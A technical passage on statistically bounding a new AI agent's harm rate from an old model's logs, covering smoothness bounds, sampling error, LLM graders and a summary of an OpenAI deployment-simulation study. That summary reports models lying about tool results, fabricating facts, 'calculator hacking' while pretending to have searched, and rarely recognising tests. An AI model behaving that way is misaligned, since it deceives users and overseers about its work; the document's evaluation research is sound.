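The bounds in the bottom row are computed without a smoothness assumption, and with 1,000 cases they still miss a quarter of the time because of sampling error. Coverage below 100% is therefore not in itself evidence against a particular L.

The high coverage for L = 4 and L = 5 is weaker evidence for those assumptions than it looks, because an interval can contain the true average even when the Lipschitz limit fails for many individual cases. Khan and colleagues take the coverage as a sign that the assumptions are quite plausible. Their simulated logs are repeated draws from 1,299 real proteins, nearly all of which have one correct class, so the true probability that a given guess is right is almost always 0 or 1. L = 5 therefore fails if two proteins of different classes are less than 0.2 apart.

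Setting L = 5 also means assuming very little, because two cases that agree on seven of the eight numbers and differ by 0.2 on the last may then have expected outcomes that differ by the full range from 0 to 1. For the office company, L = 5 would give an upper bound of 5.24%.

Passing the check provides little evidence about the unsampled region. Suppose the company's file system moves deletions of up to thirty files to a recycle bin and makes larger ones permanent. The old model never deleted more than thirty, so harm barely changes with the number of files in its logs, and a million more logs would show the same pattern. Koo and colleagues write that whether a given L is large enough is "generally unverifiable". The logs will also stop where harm begins to rise if the developer trained the old model to avoid dangerous actions.

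### Slopes in the logs as a benchmark

The logs can still suggest where to start. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* proposes a benchmark based on the slopes between pairs of logged cases, and Koo and colleagues use a version of it:

benchmark = the largest value, over all cases i, of the q-th quantile over j of |μ̂ᵢ − μ̂ⱼ| / d(i, j).

For each logged case, the analyst computes the slope to every other logged case. With q = 0.95, the analyst keeps the slope that 95% of these slopes do not exceed. The benchmark is the largest of the kept slopes. Taking a quantile prevents one noisy pair of very close cases from determining the result.

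The benchmark depends heavily on q. In the simulation in *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap*, raising q from 0.80 to 0.95 increased the benchmark from about 5 to about 14. Koo and colleagues use 0.99 to avoid a value that is too small. In the pesticide data, this gave a benchmark of 0.13 to 0.15, depending on the education group, and they reported results for L = 0.15, 0.3 and 0.6. They treat the benchmark as a reference point for choosing these values and do not claim that it estimates the smallest valid L.

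Getting L somewhat wrong need not be serious. In simulations by Koo and colleagues, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 97% of the time when L was set to half its correct value, and 93% of the time when it was set to a quarter. But the simulated outcomes mostly changed gradually, and a harm probability may not.

A more basic weakness of the benchmark is that it is always low when harms are rare. If every anchor's harm probability is between 0% and 2%, the slope between two anchors at least 0.2 apart cannot exceed 0.1. With L = 0.1, the company's upper bound is 0.46%, so it would release the model. But the low benchmark would mostly reflect how safe the old model was, which is not what the company wants to know.

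A developer can test the benchmark by hiding the logged cases in which its old model deleted more than ten files, computing the benchmark from the rest, and checking whether the resulting bounds contain the known harm rate for deletions of eleven to thirty files. If they don't, the benchmark is too low for the larger step to forty files or a whole folder. If they do, the developer has learned only that the harm rate didn't jump between ten and thirty files.

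### Reporting a curve and a breakdown value

Nobody can verify L, so reporting the interval for a range of L values is better than defending a single one. Khan and colleagues plot their Yahoo bounds this way, with Manski's bounds alongside. The table does the same for the office company, without the allowance for jumps.

| L | Interval for the harm rate | Highest harm probability allowed for deleting forty shared files | The same for emptying a department's folder |
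|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.22% to 0.46% | 1.5% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 0.2% to 0.64% | 2% | 9% |
| 0.4 | 0.2% to 1.00% | 3% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.2% to 1.18% | 3.5% | 21% |
| 1 | 0.2% to 2.08% | 6% | 41% |
| 2 | 0.2% to 3.88% | 11% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.2% to 5.24% | 26% | 100% |
| 19.8 or more | 0.2% to 8.2% | 100% | 100% |

The upper bound reaches the company's limit at L = 0.4. This is the *breakdown value*, the largest L at which the conclusion still holds. Until the far cases reach 100%, the upper bound in percentage points is

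0.2 + 0.08 + 1.8 × L.

The 0.2 is the harm from sampled actions, and the 0.08 is what the unsampled actions would add if they were as harmful as their anchors. The 1.8 is the sum of each group's share of the new model's actions multiplied by its distance, 4 × 0.05 + 4 × 0.4. Setting the total to 1 gives a breakdown value of L = 0.4. If the company also adds 0.12 points for jumps, the breakdown value falls to about 0.33. When different anchors apply at different values of L, no equation this simple works, but a computer can still find the breakdown value by trial and error because the upper bound never falls as L rises.

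*A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* recommends raising L until the conclusion fails, then asking whether harm could plausibly change that fast. The last two columns of the table help with the second step. The company's conclusion holds if its engineers are confident that emptying a department's folder does harm at most 17% of the time and that deleting forty shared files does so at most 3% of the time. If they think emptying the folder could do harm 30% of the time, the 1% limit is in doubt.

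The slopes in the logs can also be steep enough to block the new model's release. If the company's logs contained the two kinds of deletion described above, with a slope of at least 0.68, the company could not assume L = 0.4 and could not certify the limit. Similarly, in the pesticide study, the interval from Koo and colleagues for cuts of 12% or more in one class of pesticide includes no effect even at L = 0.15, roughly the benchmark. By contrast, a standard method that ignores the gap in the data finds a lower risk of high blood pressure for every cut of 8% or more.

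As with the threshold for the unsampled region, the company should choose its range of L, and the value it considers reasonable, before it sees the result.

Stricter limits have far lower breakdown values. Suppose the company tolerated at most 10 harms per 100,000 actions, or 0.01%. Even if ψ1 and the harm probability of every anchor were zero, the upper bound would be 1.8 × L percentage points, so L could be at most about 0.0056. Emptying a department's folder could then cause harm at most once in 450 times. The engineers who allowed 20 percentage points for deleting ten times as many files would have to lower that allowance to 0.22 percentage points.

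## Adding sampling error to the interval

The ends of the office company's intervals are estimates. Suppose its ψ1 of 0.2 percentage points comes from 50 harmful cases, each with an importance weight of 4. Another 100,000 logs of the same model might have contained 43 such cases, or 57. The standard error of ψ1, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is 4 × √50 / 100,000, or about 0.03 percentage points. The company measured ρ by running its new model on 2,000 logged contexts, so the 8% has a standard error of 0.6 points. Both errors affect the upper end of the Manski interval, 8.2%, so the true harm rate could be somewhat higher than that, even though the bounds assume nothing.

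### Covering the true rate or the whole interval

When the logs determine only a range for the harm rate (the identified interval), a 95% confidence interval can be designed to contain either the whole identified interval or just the true harm rate in 95% of repeated samples. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, prove that any such confidence interval contains the true harm rate at least as often as it contains the whole identified interval. A developer that cares only about the true harm rate can therefore use a smaller margin.

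The interval for the true rate can be narrower than the interval for the whole range because the true rate can be close to only one end of the range. If the true rate is 8.2%, the company misses it when the estimate of the upper end is too low, but sampling error will practically never push the estimate of the lower end from 0.2% to above 8.2%. The company can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end instead of 2.5%, which reduces the margin from 1.96 standard errors to 1.645. Its interval for the true rate is 0.15% to 9.2%, and its interval for the whole range is 0.14% to 9.4%. A 90% interval for the range is thus a 95% interval for the true value (Stoye, 2007, *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*).

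For a release decision, the company only needs to know whether the upper end of the interval is below its limit, so it can set the lower end to zero and allow for sampling error only at the upper end. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (2025) deals with a case of this kind, in which the lower bound is known to be zero. Adding 1.645 standard errors to the upper estimate then gives an interval that covers both the true value and the whole range, so the company doesn't have to choose between them. Its interval is 0% to 9.2%.

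### Narrow intervals and rare harms

A margin of 1.645 standard errors at both ends is too small when ρ is close to zero. The two ends then nearly coincide, and the interval can miss the true rate on either side, with a 5% chance each. It is right only 90% of the time. It is also shorter than the ordinary 95% confidence interval for a model with full overlap, although the developer knows less. Imbens and Manski correct this by letting the margin depend on the width. The number of standard errors, C, solves

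Φ(C + width / SE) − Φ(−C) = 0.95,

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, the width is the estimated upper end minus the lower end, and SE is the larger of their two standard errors. If the width is zero, C is 1.96. If the width equals one standard error, C is 1.68, and beyond two standard errors it is practically 1.645. The company's interval is 13 standard errors wide, so the correction makes no difference to it.

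Stoye (2009) showed that this correction implicitly requires the error in the estimated width to vanish unusually fast as the true width approaches zero. Missing survey answers meet this requirement because if everyone in the population would answer, no sample has missing answers. According to *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters* (2020), the requirement holds in practice only if the upper estimate can never fall below the lower one.

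This gives the developer a reason to measure ρ by counting unsampled actions among the new model's outputs, since that estimate can't be negative. The other estimate, 1 minus the mean importance weight, is negative whenever chance pushes the mean above 1. A developer that has only the mean weight needs a different method when ρ is small. Stoye offers one that treats a small estimated width as zero when choosing the margin, which is the cautious choice.

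All these margins fail if the logs contain no harm. In the folder example, none of the 300 cases in which the agent asked the owner did harm, so the estimated standard error and the margin are both zero. But if asking did harm 1% of the time, about one log in twenty would still show 300 harmless cases. The developer should therefore use 1% as the upper limit on the harm rate from asking. Imbens and Manski exclude this situation by assuming that the outcome's variance stays above some positive minimum, but a developer can't take that for granted when harms are rare.

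### The smallest of many noisy anchors

The Lipschitz upper bound for an unsampled case is the smallest of the limits from all its anchors. If the anchors' harm probabilities are estimates, the smallest limit tends to come from an anchor whose estimate is too low.

Suppose an unsampled deletion has 50 anchors at the same distance, each with a true harm probability of 1% and 100 labelled cases. Each anchor has a 37% chance of showing no harm in those cases, so about 18 of the 50 will show none. The estimated bound will therefore almost certainly start from 0% instead of 1%. Labelling 1,000 cases per anchor would typically raise the smallest estimate only to around 0.4%. Adding anchors makes the error worse because each one is another chance to get a low estimate.

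An error of one percentage point can change the company's conclusion, even though it is small next to the 20 points that the Lipschitz limit allows for emptying a department's folder. The company's unsampled actions make up 8% of the total, so the error lowers its upper bound by 0.08 points. With L = 0.42, the correct upper bound is 1.04% and the estimated one is 0.96%. The company would conclude that its model meets the 1% limit when the logs and the assumption don't establish that. The lower bound is too high because it uses the largest of many noisy values, so the interval is too narrow at both ends.

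Khan and colleagues warn that Imbens and Manski's method does not extend to smoothness bounds, because these bounds, unlike Manski's, require estimating the probability of harm at particular points. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), which evaluates ways of matching reviewers to papers, applied the method to Lipschitz bounds anyway. The paper acknowledges that the necessary conditions are hard to verify there, but reports that two versions of the method, with different conditions, gave nearly identical intervals. This agreement is weak reassurance, since any bias in the estimated endpoints would affect both versions.

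### How much data the sharp bounds need

Khan and colleagues prove that the expected squared error of their estimated bound shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−2/(d+2)), where n is the number of logged cases and d is the number of variables that define the distance. They also prove that no estimator can improve on this rate by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. The error is the square root of this, so halving it takes about 2^(d+2) times as much data, which is 16 times for two variables, 128 times for five and 1,024 times for eight. Halving the error of Manski's bounds takes four times as much data, however many variables there are.

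The exponent comes from balancing two errors. To estimate the harm probability at one anchor, the analyst averages the outcomes of nearby cases. These cases differ slightly from the anchor, which introduces an error proportional to the radius of the neighbourhood. Halving this error requires halving the radius, which divides the neighbourhood's volume by 2^d. Halving the random error as well requires the smaller neighbourhood to contain four times as many cases as the larger one did. Halving both errors therefore takes 2^d × 4, or 2^(d+2), times as much data.

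For a raw text embedding of 300 numbers, the factor is about 10^91. Khan and colleagues caution against using their method in very high dimensions. The rate describes the hardest functions that a Lipschitz limit allows. Harm may depend on only a few directions in the embedding, but a developer that relies on this is making another assumption. A distance based on two quantities, such as the number of files and the number of people who use the folder, avoids most of the problem.

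### Widening every anchor first

The most direct way to correct the bias is to replace each anchor's estimate with a cautious upper limit before taking the smallest. These limits can come from a *simultaneous band*, a set of limits wide enough that all of them hold at once 95% of the time. Ben-Michael and colleagues use such a band in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021), a study of pre-trial risk assessments.

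Allowing for sampling error can raise the bounds substantially. With 50 anchors, a simple version allows each limit a 0.1% chance of error. An anchor with no harm in 100 cases then gets an upper limit of 6.7%, because a harm probability of 6.7% would produce 100 harmless cases only 0.1% of the time. With L = 0.5 and a distance of 0.05, the bound on deleting forty shared files rises from 3.5% to about 9.2%. If the anchors for the far cases are equally noisy, the upper bound on the company's harm rate rises from 1.18% to 1.63%.

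In a test on the Yeast data, Khan and colleagues found that the intervals of Ben-Michael and colleagues were 43% to 58% wider than their own. They averaged 1,000 trials for each of six sample sizes, from 500 to 3,000 cases, with L = 1. Bands are hard to construct for continuous variables, so to construct one they had to use only whether each of the eight variables was below 0.5.

A release decision needs some of the extra width as protection against sampling error. Khan and colleagues call the extra width needlessly loose for evaluating a policy, but their own intervals contain no margin for sampling error, and with small logs even their Manski intervals often missed the truth. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* makes the related criticism that Khan and colleagues' guarantees depend on how well their fitted model predicts outcomes where overlap holds, and can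 weaken when the fit is imperfect.

### Averaging anchors instead of picking the smallest

Every anchor gives a valid upper limit, so any weighted average of those limits is also valid, as long as the analyst chooses the weights without looking at the outcomes. The 50 anchors have 5,000 labels in total. If 1% of the labels record harm, the standard error is 0.14 percentage points. The upper limit for deleting forty shared files is then 1% + 2.5% + 1.645 × 0.14%, or about 3.7%, compared with 9.2% from the band. If the anchors' true harm probabilities differ, an average gives a wider bound than the smallest true limit would, but its error is easy to calculate.

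*Finite-Sample Optimal Estimation and Inference on Average Treatment Effects Under Unconfoundedness* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2017) develops this idea into *bias-aware* intervals for treatment effects. The estimate is a weighted sum of outcomes, and the Lipschitz limit determines the largest bias it can have. Let b be that bias divided by the standard error. The margin is c(b) standard errors, where c(b) is the 95th percentile of the absolute value of a normal variable with mean b and variance 1. The value of c(b) is the usual 1.96 when b is 0 and rises to 2.65 when b is 1.

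Including more distant anchors reduces random error but increases the possible bias, and the weights balance the two. Armstrong and Kolesár compute the weights that make the interval shortest. When L is large enough, these weights use a single match for each case. With more data, the interval approaches the identified interval instead of shrinking to a point. A conventional interval that ignores the bias shrinks around the wrong number, so it contains the true value less and less often as the data grow. Their results also imply that the analyst must specify L in advance.

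Applying the worst case to all the data is too cautious when most of it has good overlap. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* uses an ordinary confidence interval for the sampled part, ψ1, and a bias-aware one only for the rest. This suits a developer because estimating ψ1 requires no smoothness assumption.

### Moving the anchors inside the sampled region

Koo and colleagues also avoid choosing anchors by their outcomes. They use the nearest point of the sampled region as the only anchor for each unsampled case. This creates a different difficulty, because the nearest point always lies on the region's boundary. A boundary has no thickness, so with continuous variables the chance that a logged case lies exactly on it is zero. Many unsampled cases may also share one boundary point. Koo and colleagues prove that standard error calculations can break down as a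 result. Their solution is to move the anchors slightly inward:

1. Find the nearest boundary point for each unsampled case, and call the distance to it r.
2. Continue along the same straight line into the region, by ε × (1 − e^(−r/ε)). This is always less than ε, a small distance that the analyst chooses. Cases further outside get anchors further inside, so no two cases share an anchor.
3. Apply the Lipschitz limit to the whole distance from the case to its new anchor.
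4. Predict the outcome at each anchor with a fitted model, and correct the predictions with reweighted outcomes from logged cases in the same thin layer. To obtain the weights, train a classifier to tell logged cases from anchors.
5. Repeat this for several values of ε, compute a margin large enough for all of them at once, and keep the range that all the resulting intervals share.

For the company, ε = 0.02 would move the anchors inward by 0.018 for the near cases and 0.02 for the far ones. If L = 0.5 and the anchors still have a harm probability of 1%, the upper bound rises from 1.18% to 1.26%. A smaller ε would raise the bound less, but the layer would be thinner and contain fewer logged cases, and the variance grows at least in proportion to 1/ε. With Step 5, the analyst doesn't have to guess the best ε. Imbens and Manski's formula works again for any single ε chosen in advance.

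### How the methods performed in simulations

Koo and colleagues tested their method on simulated data with two treatments, where the new policy reduced one treatment by 30%. They used three treatment distributions, two outcome models and sample sizes from 500 to 5,000, and ran each combination 500 times. Their 95% intervals contained the true effect at least 95% of the time in every setting.

When a standard doubly robust method relied on its fitted model outside the sampled region, its intervals contained the original effect 59% to 97% of the time, depending on how many of the new policy's cases fell outside that region. Larger samples did not steadily improve this rate. Trimming, which drops poorly supported cases and estimates the effect for the rest, produced intervals that contained the original effect 37% of the time with 500 observations and 5% of the time with 5,000. These intervals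 were accurate for the remaining cases, so more data narrowed them around the effect for those cases instead of the original effect.

The intervals of Koo and colleagues tolerated an L that was too small partly because their coverage was higher than needed. With 2,000 observations and the correct L, they contained the truth 99% of the time. Reducing L to a quarter of that value narrowed them by 27% on average, and coverage fell below 95% in four of the six settings. A developer can't rely on this extra coverage, because the sampling margin shrinks as the logs grow but the error from a wrong L does not.

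### Pesticides and blood pressure in 259 women

In the pesticide study, Koo and colleagues first considered reducing all seven pesticide classes together. Even at a 20% reduction, at least 97% of the resulting exposures stayed inside the sampled region. Lack of overlap accounted for less than 5% of the interval's width, and nearly all the rest came from sampling error. The standard method gave almost the same interval, and both intervals included zero effect.

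Reducing only neonicotinoids, one class of insecticide, by 5% left a quarter of the exposures outside the region, and reducing them by 20% left nearly half outside. With L = 0.15, the new method found lower risk only for reductions of 4% to 7% and at 11%.

Those findings were not robust. The margin comes from random simulation, and when Koo and colleagues used 20,000 draws instead of 200, the result at 11% disappeared and a new one appeared at 3%. Removing the sparsest observations before drawing the region eliminated all the findings from the 200-draw analysis.

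The main analysis also used the same women to draw the region and to estimate the effect. The method's theory does not cover this, although simulations supported it. When Koo and colleagues drew the region from one part of the sample and tested it on the rest, 71% of the held-out women fell outside it before any reduction in pesticides. At a 20% reduction in neonicotinoids, the interval became 4.2 times as wide. The region had eight dimensions, and each education group contained only 38 to 99 women. A text embedding has many more dimensions, so a developer should check how many held-out logs from its old model fall outside a region drawn from the others.

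### The office company's margin

Suppose the company averages 50 anchors with 100 labels each, as above, and uses them for both its near and far cases. With L = 0.5, its upper bound of 1.18% has three sources of error. The standard error of ψ1 is 0.03 percentage points. The anchors add 0.01 points, since they affect only 8% of actions. The largest error, 0.09 points, comes from having found 80 near and 80 far actions in a sample of 2,000. If these errors are independent, the combined standard error is about 0.10 points. Adding 1.645 times that raises the upper bound to 1.34%, and the breakdown value of L falls from 0.40 to about 0.34.

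The largest error, which comes from estimating ρ, is also the easiest to reduce because measuring ρ requires no labels. If the company runs the new model on 20,000 logged contexts instead of 2,000 and the proportions stay the same, the upper bound with its margin falls to 1.25%, and the breakdown value rises to about 0.37.

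## Running the new model on logged prompts and grading its answers

To measure ρ, the office company ran its new model on logged contexts and recorded the actions it chose. The company now lacks only harm labels for this sample, which an automatic grader can supply cheaply. According to *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), many teams already compare AI systems by generating answers and scoring them with a language model.

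Let ĝ(z) be the grader's label for case z, which is 1 for harm and 0 for no harm. For N answers from the new model,

estimate = (1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(zⱼ).

Grading the new model's answers to logged prompts requires no importance weights or record of the old model's probabilities. It is still a form of imputation, with the grader as the outcome model. A grader probably makes better guesses about unfamiliar actions than a model fitted to the logs, because its training covered far more than the old model's behaviour. But the developer can check its labels against real outcomes only where the old model acted. Landesberg and Narayan write that calibrating a grader on an old model's answers is always off-policy, whether or not the actions are.

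### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published test of this approach is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI released in June 2026. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
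2. Generate the next reply with the new model, in an environment as close to the real product as possible.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a grader prompt for each category of misbehaviour. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

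The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with file attachments. The graders, which ran on GPT-5 Thinking, covered 20 categories. Eleven concerned content that OpenAI does not allow, such as hate or help with violence. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before looking at the data used to test them.

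Models seldom recognise the simulation as a test, which is an advantage over tests written by hand. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every group of traditional tests.

The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. OpenAI's existing method uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, and it covers nine of the categories. Across three releases, 13 rates in those categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of 12 (92%) and the existing method 7 (54%). Three of the existing method's six misses were for extremism, where it measured a rate of 0.0% for every model and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right on 9 of the 10 remaining changes and the existing method on 7.

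Predicting the rates themselves was harder. The median forecast in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) was off by a factor of 1.5, but some were much further off. The table shows rates for GPT-5.4 in six of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's rate after release |
|---|---|---|---|
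| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would do this as often as GPT-5.2 did would have been wrong by a factor of about three.

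Across all 20 categories, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that rates would not change (p = 0.66). It was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. This is partly inevitable, since assuming no change works well for categories that hardly change, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories those will be.

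For a release decision, the direction of the errors matters more than their average size. According to the published figures, the forecast for GPT-5.4 was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in nine categories, and it was too low in all nine. A developer relying on these forecasts would have underestimated how often the model misbehaved in those categories.

### Changed prompts and an unfaithful test environment

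A forecast can fail because users send the new model different prompts, or because the test environment differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own conversations. Any remaining difference from the real rate then had to come mainly from the environment. The difference between this run and the one on GPT-5.2's prompts showed the effect of changed prompts.

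The environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the real product, and they have since corrected it. That is encouraging, but with an error of that size, a forecast of 0.5% could still mean a true rate of 1.25%, which is above the office company's limit.

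Before release, a developer can run a similar check by having the *old* model answer its own logged prompts again and comparing the share of new replies that are flagged with the share flagged in the logs. If the two shares differ by more than chance would explain, the difference comes from the environment, because the model and prompts are the same. Testing an agent also requires realistic tool outputs, which become harder to simulate as tasks get longer.

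Changed prompts may matter more for agents than this study suggests. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions were within a factor of about three on average, but errors in the six categories most connected with agents were about 37 times as large as in the others. Old chat prompts contain little of the work that leads to failures in those six categories.

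Sample size also limits the method, and OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. New kinds of misbehaviour are even harder to measure, because someone has to notice them before anyone can write a grader prompt. The automatic search would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This is good evidence that the search can find new misbehaviour, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour.

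### Using the same grader before and after release

The comparison in step 5 tests the simulation but not the grader. Suppose 2% of a new model's replies are harmful, both in simulation and after release, and the grader misses three out of four of them. It flags 0.5% of replies in both cases, so the forecast appears perfect even though the true rate is four times as high. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that their graders "have been validated but may be imperfect". The last column of the table above therefore gives flagged replies, not confirmed misbehaviour.

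Switching to another grader helps only if the two make different mistakes. When Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to compare 15 models from four developers, they worried that it might be "marking its own homework". They repeated the comparison with o3 as the grader and got almost the same ranking. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so this check would miss any leniency that OpenAI's models share.

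The office company is better placed to check its grader because its logs record whether harm followed. It can run the grader on the old model's actions and compare the labels with the recorded outcomes. It still has to decide how far those results apply to the new model.

### A grader's accuracy depends on what it grades

The standard correction uses two error rates, which the developer measures on cases with known labels:

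corrected rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate).

The detection rate is the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless answers it flags. If a grader flags 3% of answers, detects 80% of harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, the corrected harm rate is 2.5%. But if it detects only 40% of the *new* model's harmful answers, the true rate is 5.1%, about twice the corrected rate.

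*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) states that applying these error rates to a different set of answers assumes the grader's behaviour depends only on the true label and is the same in both sets. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption with exam questions, which have known answers. Fiedler measured the grader's detection rate (the share of correct answers it marked correct) minus its false alarm rate (the share of incorrect answers it marked correct). This difference is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses.

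The grader Gemma 4 31B scored 0.67 on Qwen 2.5 7B's mathematics answers and 0.64 on Gemma 3 12B's. On their biology answers, it scored 0.53 and 0.18. A developer that measured the grader's accuracy only on Qwen's biology answers would have trusted its labels for Gemma 3's far too much. In one comparison, using the same grader error rates for both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better.

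*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that reweighting the labelled cases to resemble the new ones works only if the labelled cases cover everything in the new set. This is the overlap condition again, so reweighting doesn't avoid the difficulty.

Landesberg and Narayan propose that the developer obtain trusted labels for a small sample of the new model's answers and check whether the grader's average error is zero. If it isn't, the developer must recalibrate the grader or decline to report a rate. They tried this on five systems and 4,961 prompts. A calibration based on one system worked for three similar ones but failed for a fifth that they had made deliberately unhelpful, where the calibrated scores were 0.31 too high on average. Their trusted labels came from GPT-5, not from people or observed outcomes.

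This test is worth running, but it can miss rare harms. If the grader misses a harm in 1% of the new model's answers, a sample of 300 answers read by people has a 5% chance of containing none of those misses. People reading transcripts also can't see later consequences, so they will make some of the same errors as the grader.

### OTROPE matches each new answer to its nearest labelled one

OTROPE, the method by Xiang and colleagues for evaluating language models from old labels, corrects the grader without any labels for the new model. Write e(z) for the grader's error on a labelled case, which is the true label minus the grader's label. The estimate is

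(1/N) Σⱼ ĝ(zⱼ) + Σᵢ wᵢ · e(zᵢ).

The first sum is the share of the new model's N answers that the grader flags. The second is a weighted average of the grader's errors on the old model's labelled cases. The weights wᵢ come from *optimal transport*, the mathematics of moving goods from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Let γᵢⱼ be the amount that labelled case i supplies to new answer j, and let d(i, j) be the distance between them. The method chooses the weights and the amounts together, to minimise

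Σᵢ Σⱼ γᵢⱼ · d(i, j),

under these constraints:

- each new answer j receives 1/N in total, so Σᵢ γᵢⱼ = 1/N;
- each labelled case i supplies wᵢ in total, so Σⱼ γᵢⱼ = wᵢ;
- no amount is negative.

An ordinary transport problem is like supplying shops from warehouses with limited stock. If the nearest warehouse runs out, a shop must order from one further away. Here the stocks are the weights wᵢ, and the method can choose them freely, so no warehouse can run out. Each new answer therefore takes its whole 1/N from the closest labelled case, since no other choice gives a smaller total distance. The weight wᵢ is the share of new answers for which case i is the nearest.

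Call the nearest labelled case to answer j its match, m(j). The whole estimate becomes

(1/N) Σⱼ [ĝ(zⱼ) + e(m(j))].

So the method grades each new answer and adds the grader's error on the most similar labelled answer. Xiang and colleagues use this nearest match in a proof about how fast the estimate improves with more data. Their software spreads each answer over several nearby cases, because a smoothed problem is easier to optimise. A developer who wants the exact solution can skip the optimisation and search for each answer's nearest neighbour.

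### From a point estimate to an interval

The match's error is a stand-in for the grader's unknown error on the new answer. If the grader's average error changes by at most Lₑ per unit of distance, the two differ by at most Lₑ · d(j, m(j)). Averaging over the unsampled actions gives

harm probability of unsampled actions = flagged share + matched correction ± Lₑ × mean distance to the match.

Xiang and colleagues assume such a limit and prove a version of this inequality. They use it to show that their estimate approaches the truth as data accumulates, provided that old answers cover the region where the new ones fall, because the mean distance then shrinks to zero. In the unsampled region the mean distance stays above zero, so the last term remains and the result is an interval, though they report only the point estimate.

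Suppose the office company runs its new model on 20,000 logged contexts and finds 1,600 unsampled actions, half of them at a distance of 0.05 from the nearest logged case and half at 0.4, for a mean distance of 0.225. The grader flags 32 of the 1,600 actions, or 2%. Another 8 have a match that did harm that the grader missed, which adds a correction of 0.5 percentage points. With Lₑ = 0.1, the mean distance adds a further 2.25 points. The unsampled actions therefore do harm at most 4.75% of the time. They make up 8% of all actions, so they add at most 0.38 points to the 0.2 from sampled actions.

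The upper bound on the total harm rate is 0.58%, below the 1% limit. The point estimate is 0.40% and the lower bound is 0.22%. The earlier bound, which relies on a limit on how fast harm itself can change, was 1.18%, too high for the company to release the model. The improvement depends on the error constant, as the table shows.

| Grader | Error constant Lₑ | Highest average harm probability of unsampled actions | Upper bound on the harm rate |
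|---|---|---|---|
| Labels every action harmless | 0.5 | 1% + 11.25% = 12.25% | 1.18% |
| Flags 2%, correction of 0.5 points | 0.5 | 2.5% + 11.25% = 13.75% | 1.30% |
| The same | 0.33 | 2.5% + 7.5% = 10% | 1.00% |
| The same | 0.1 | 2.5% + 2.25% = 4.75% | 0.58% |

The first row describes a useless grader. Its error on any case equals the harm probability, so limiting the error is the same as limiting harm, and the company gets its old bound back. A real grader improves on this only if its error changes more slowly with distance than harm does. With Lₑ = 0.5, the grader makes the bound slightly worse. The breakdown value for Lₑ is 0.33, compared with 0.4 for the Lipschitz constant of harm, so the grader gives the company no margin unless its errors are smooth.

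Xiang and colleagues expect a good grader's errors to be smooth, and they say this is why correcting a grader worked better in their tests than using the old labels alone. They check two of their assumptions on real data, but not the limit on how fast the error changes (Lₑ). A developer can test Lₑ on its logs in the same way as L, but neither test covers actions the old model never took.

Sampling error also matters because the matches for unsampled actions tend to lie at the edge of the logs, where there are few cases. If the 1,600 actions shared only 100 matches, each match would represent 16 actions on average, and a single missed harm among those matches would change the correction by about one percentage point. The company should report how many different matches it used. Because it selects each match by distance, without looking at the outcome, it avoids the bias that comes from choosing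 the lowest of many noisy anchors.

### How well OTROPE worked

Xiang and colleagues tested OTROPE on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes on pairs of model answers. They estimated how often GPT-4 beats a group of weaker models, using 1,600 labelled comparisons for Koala 13B, which served as the old model. GPT-4's true win rate was 75.5%. With a majority vote of five small graders, OTROPE was off by 2.9 percentage points on average. A doubly robust estimator was off by 13.0 points, and a single much larger grader, DeepSeek-V3.1, was off by 15.3.

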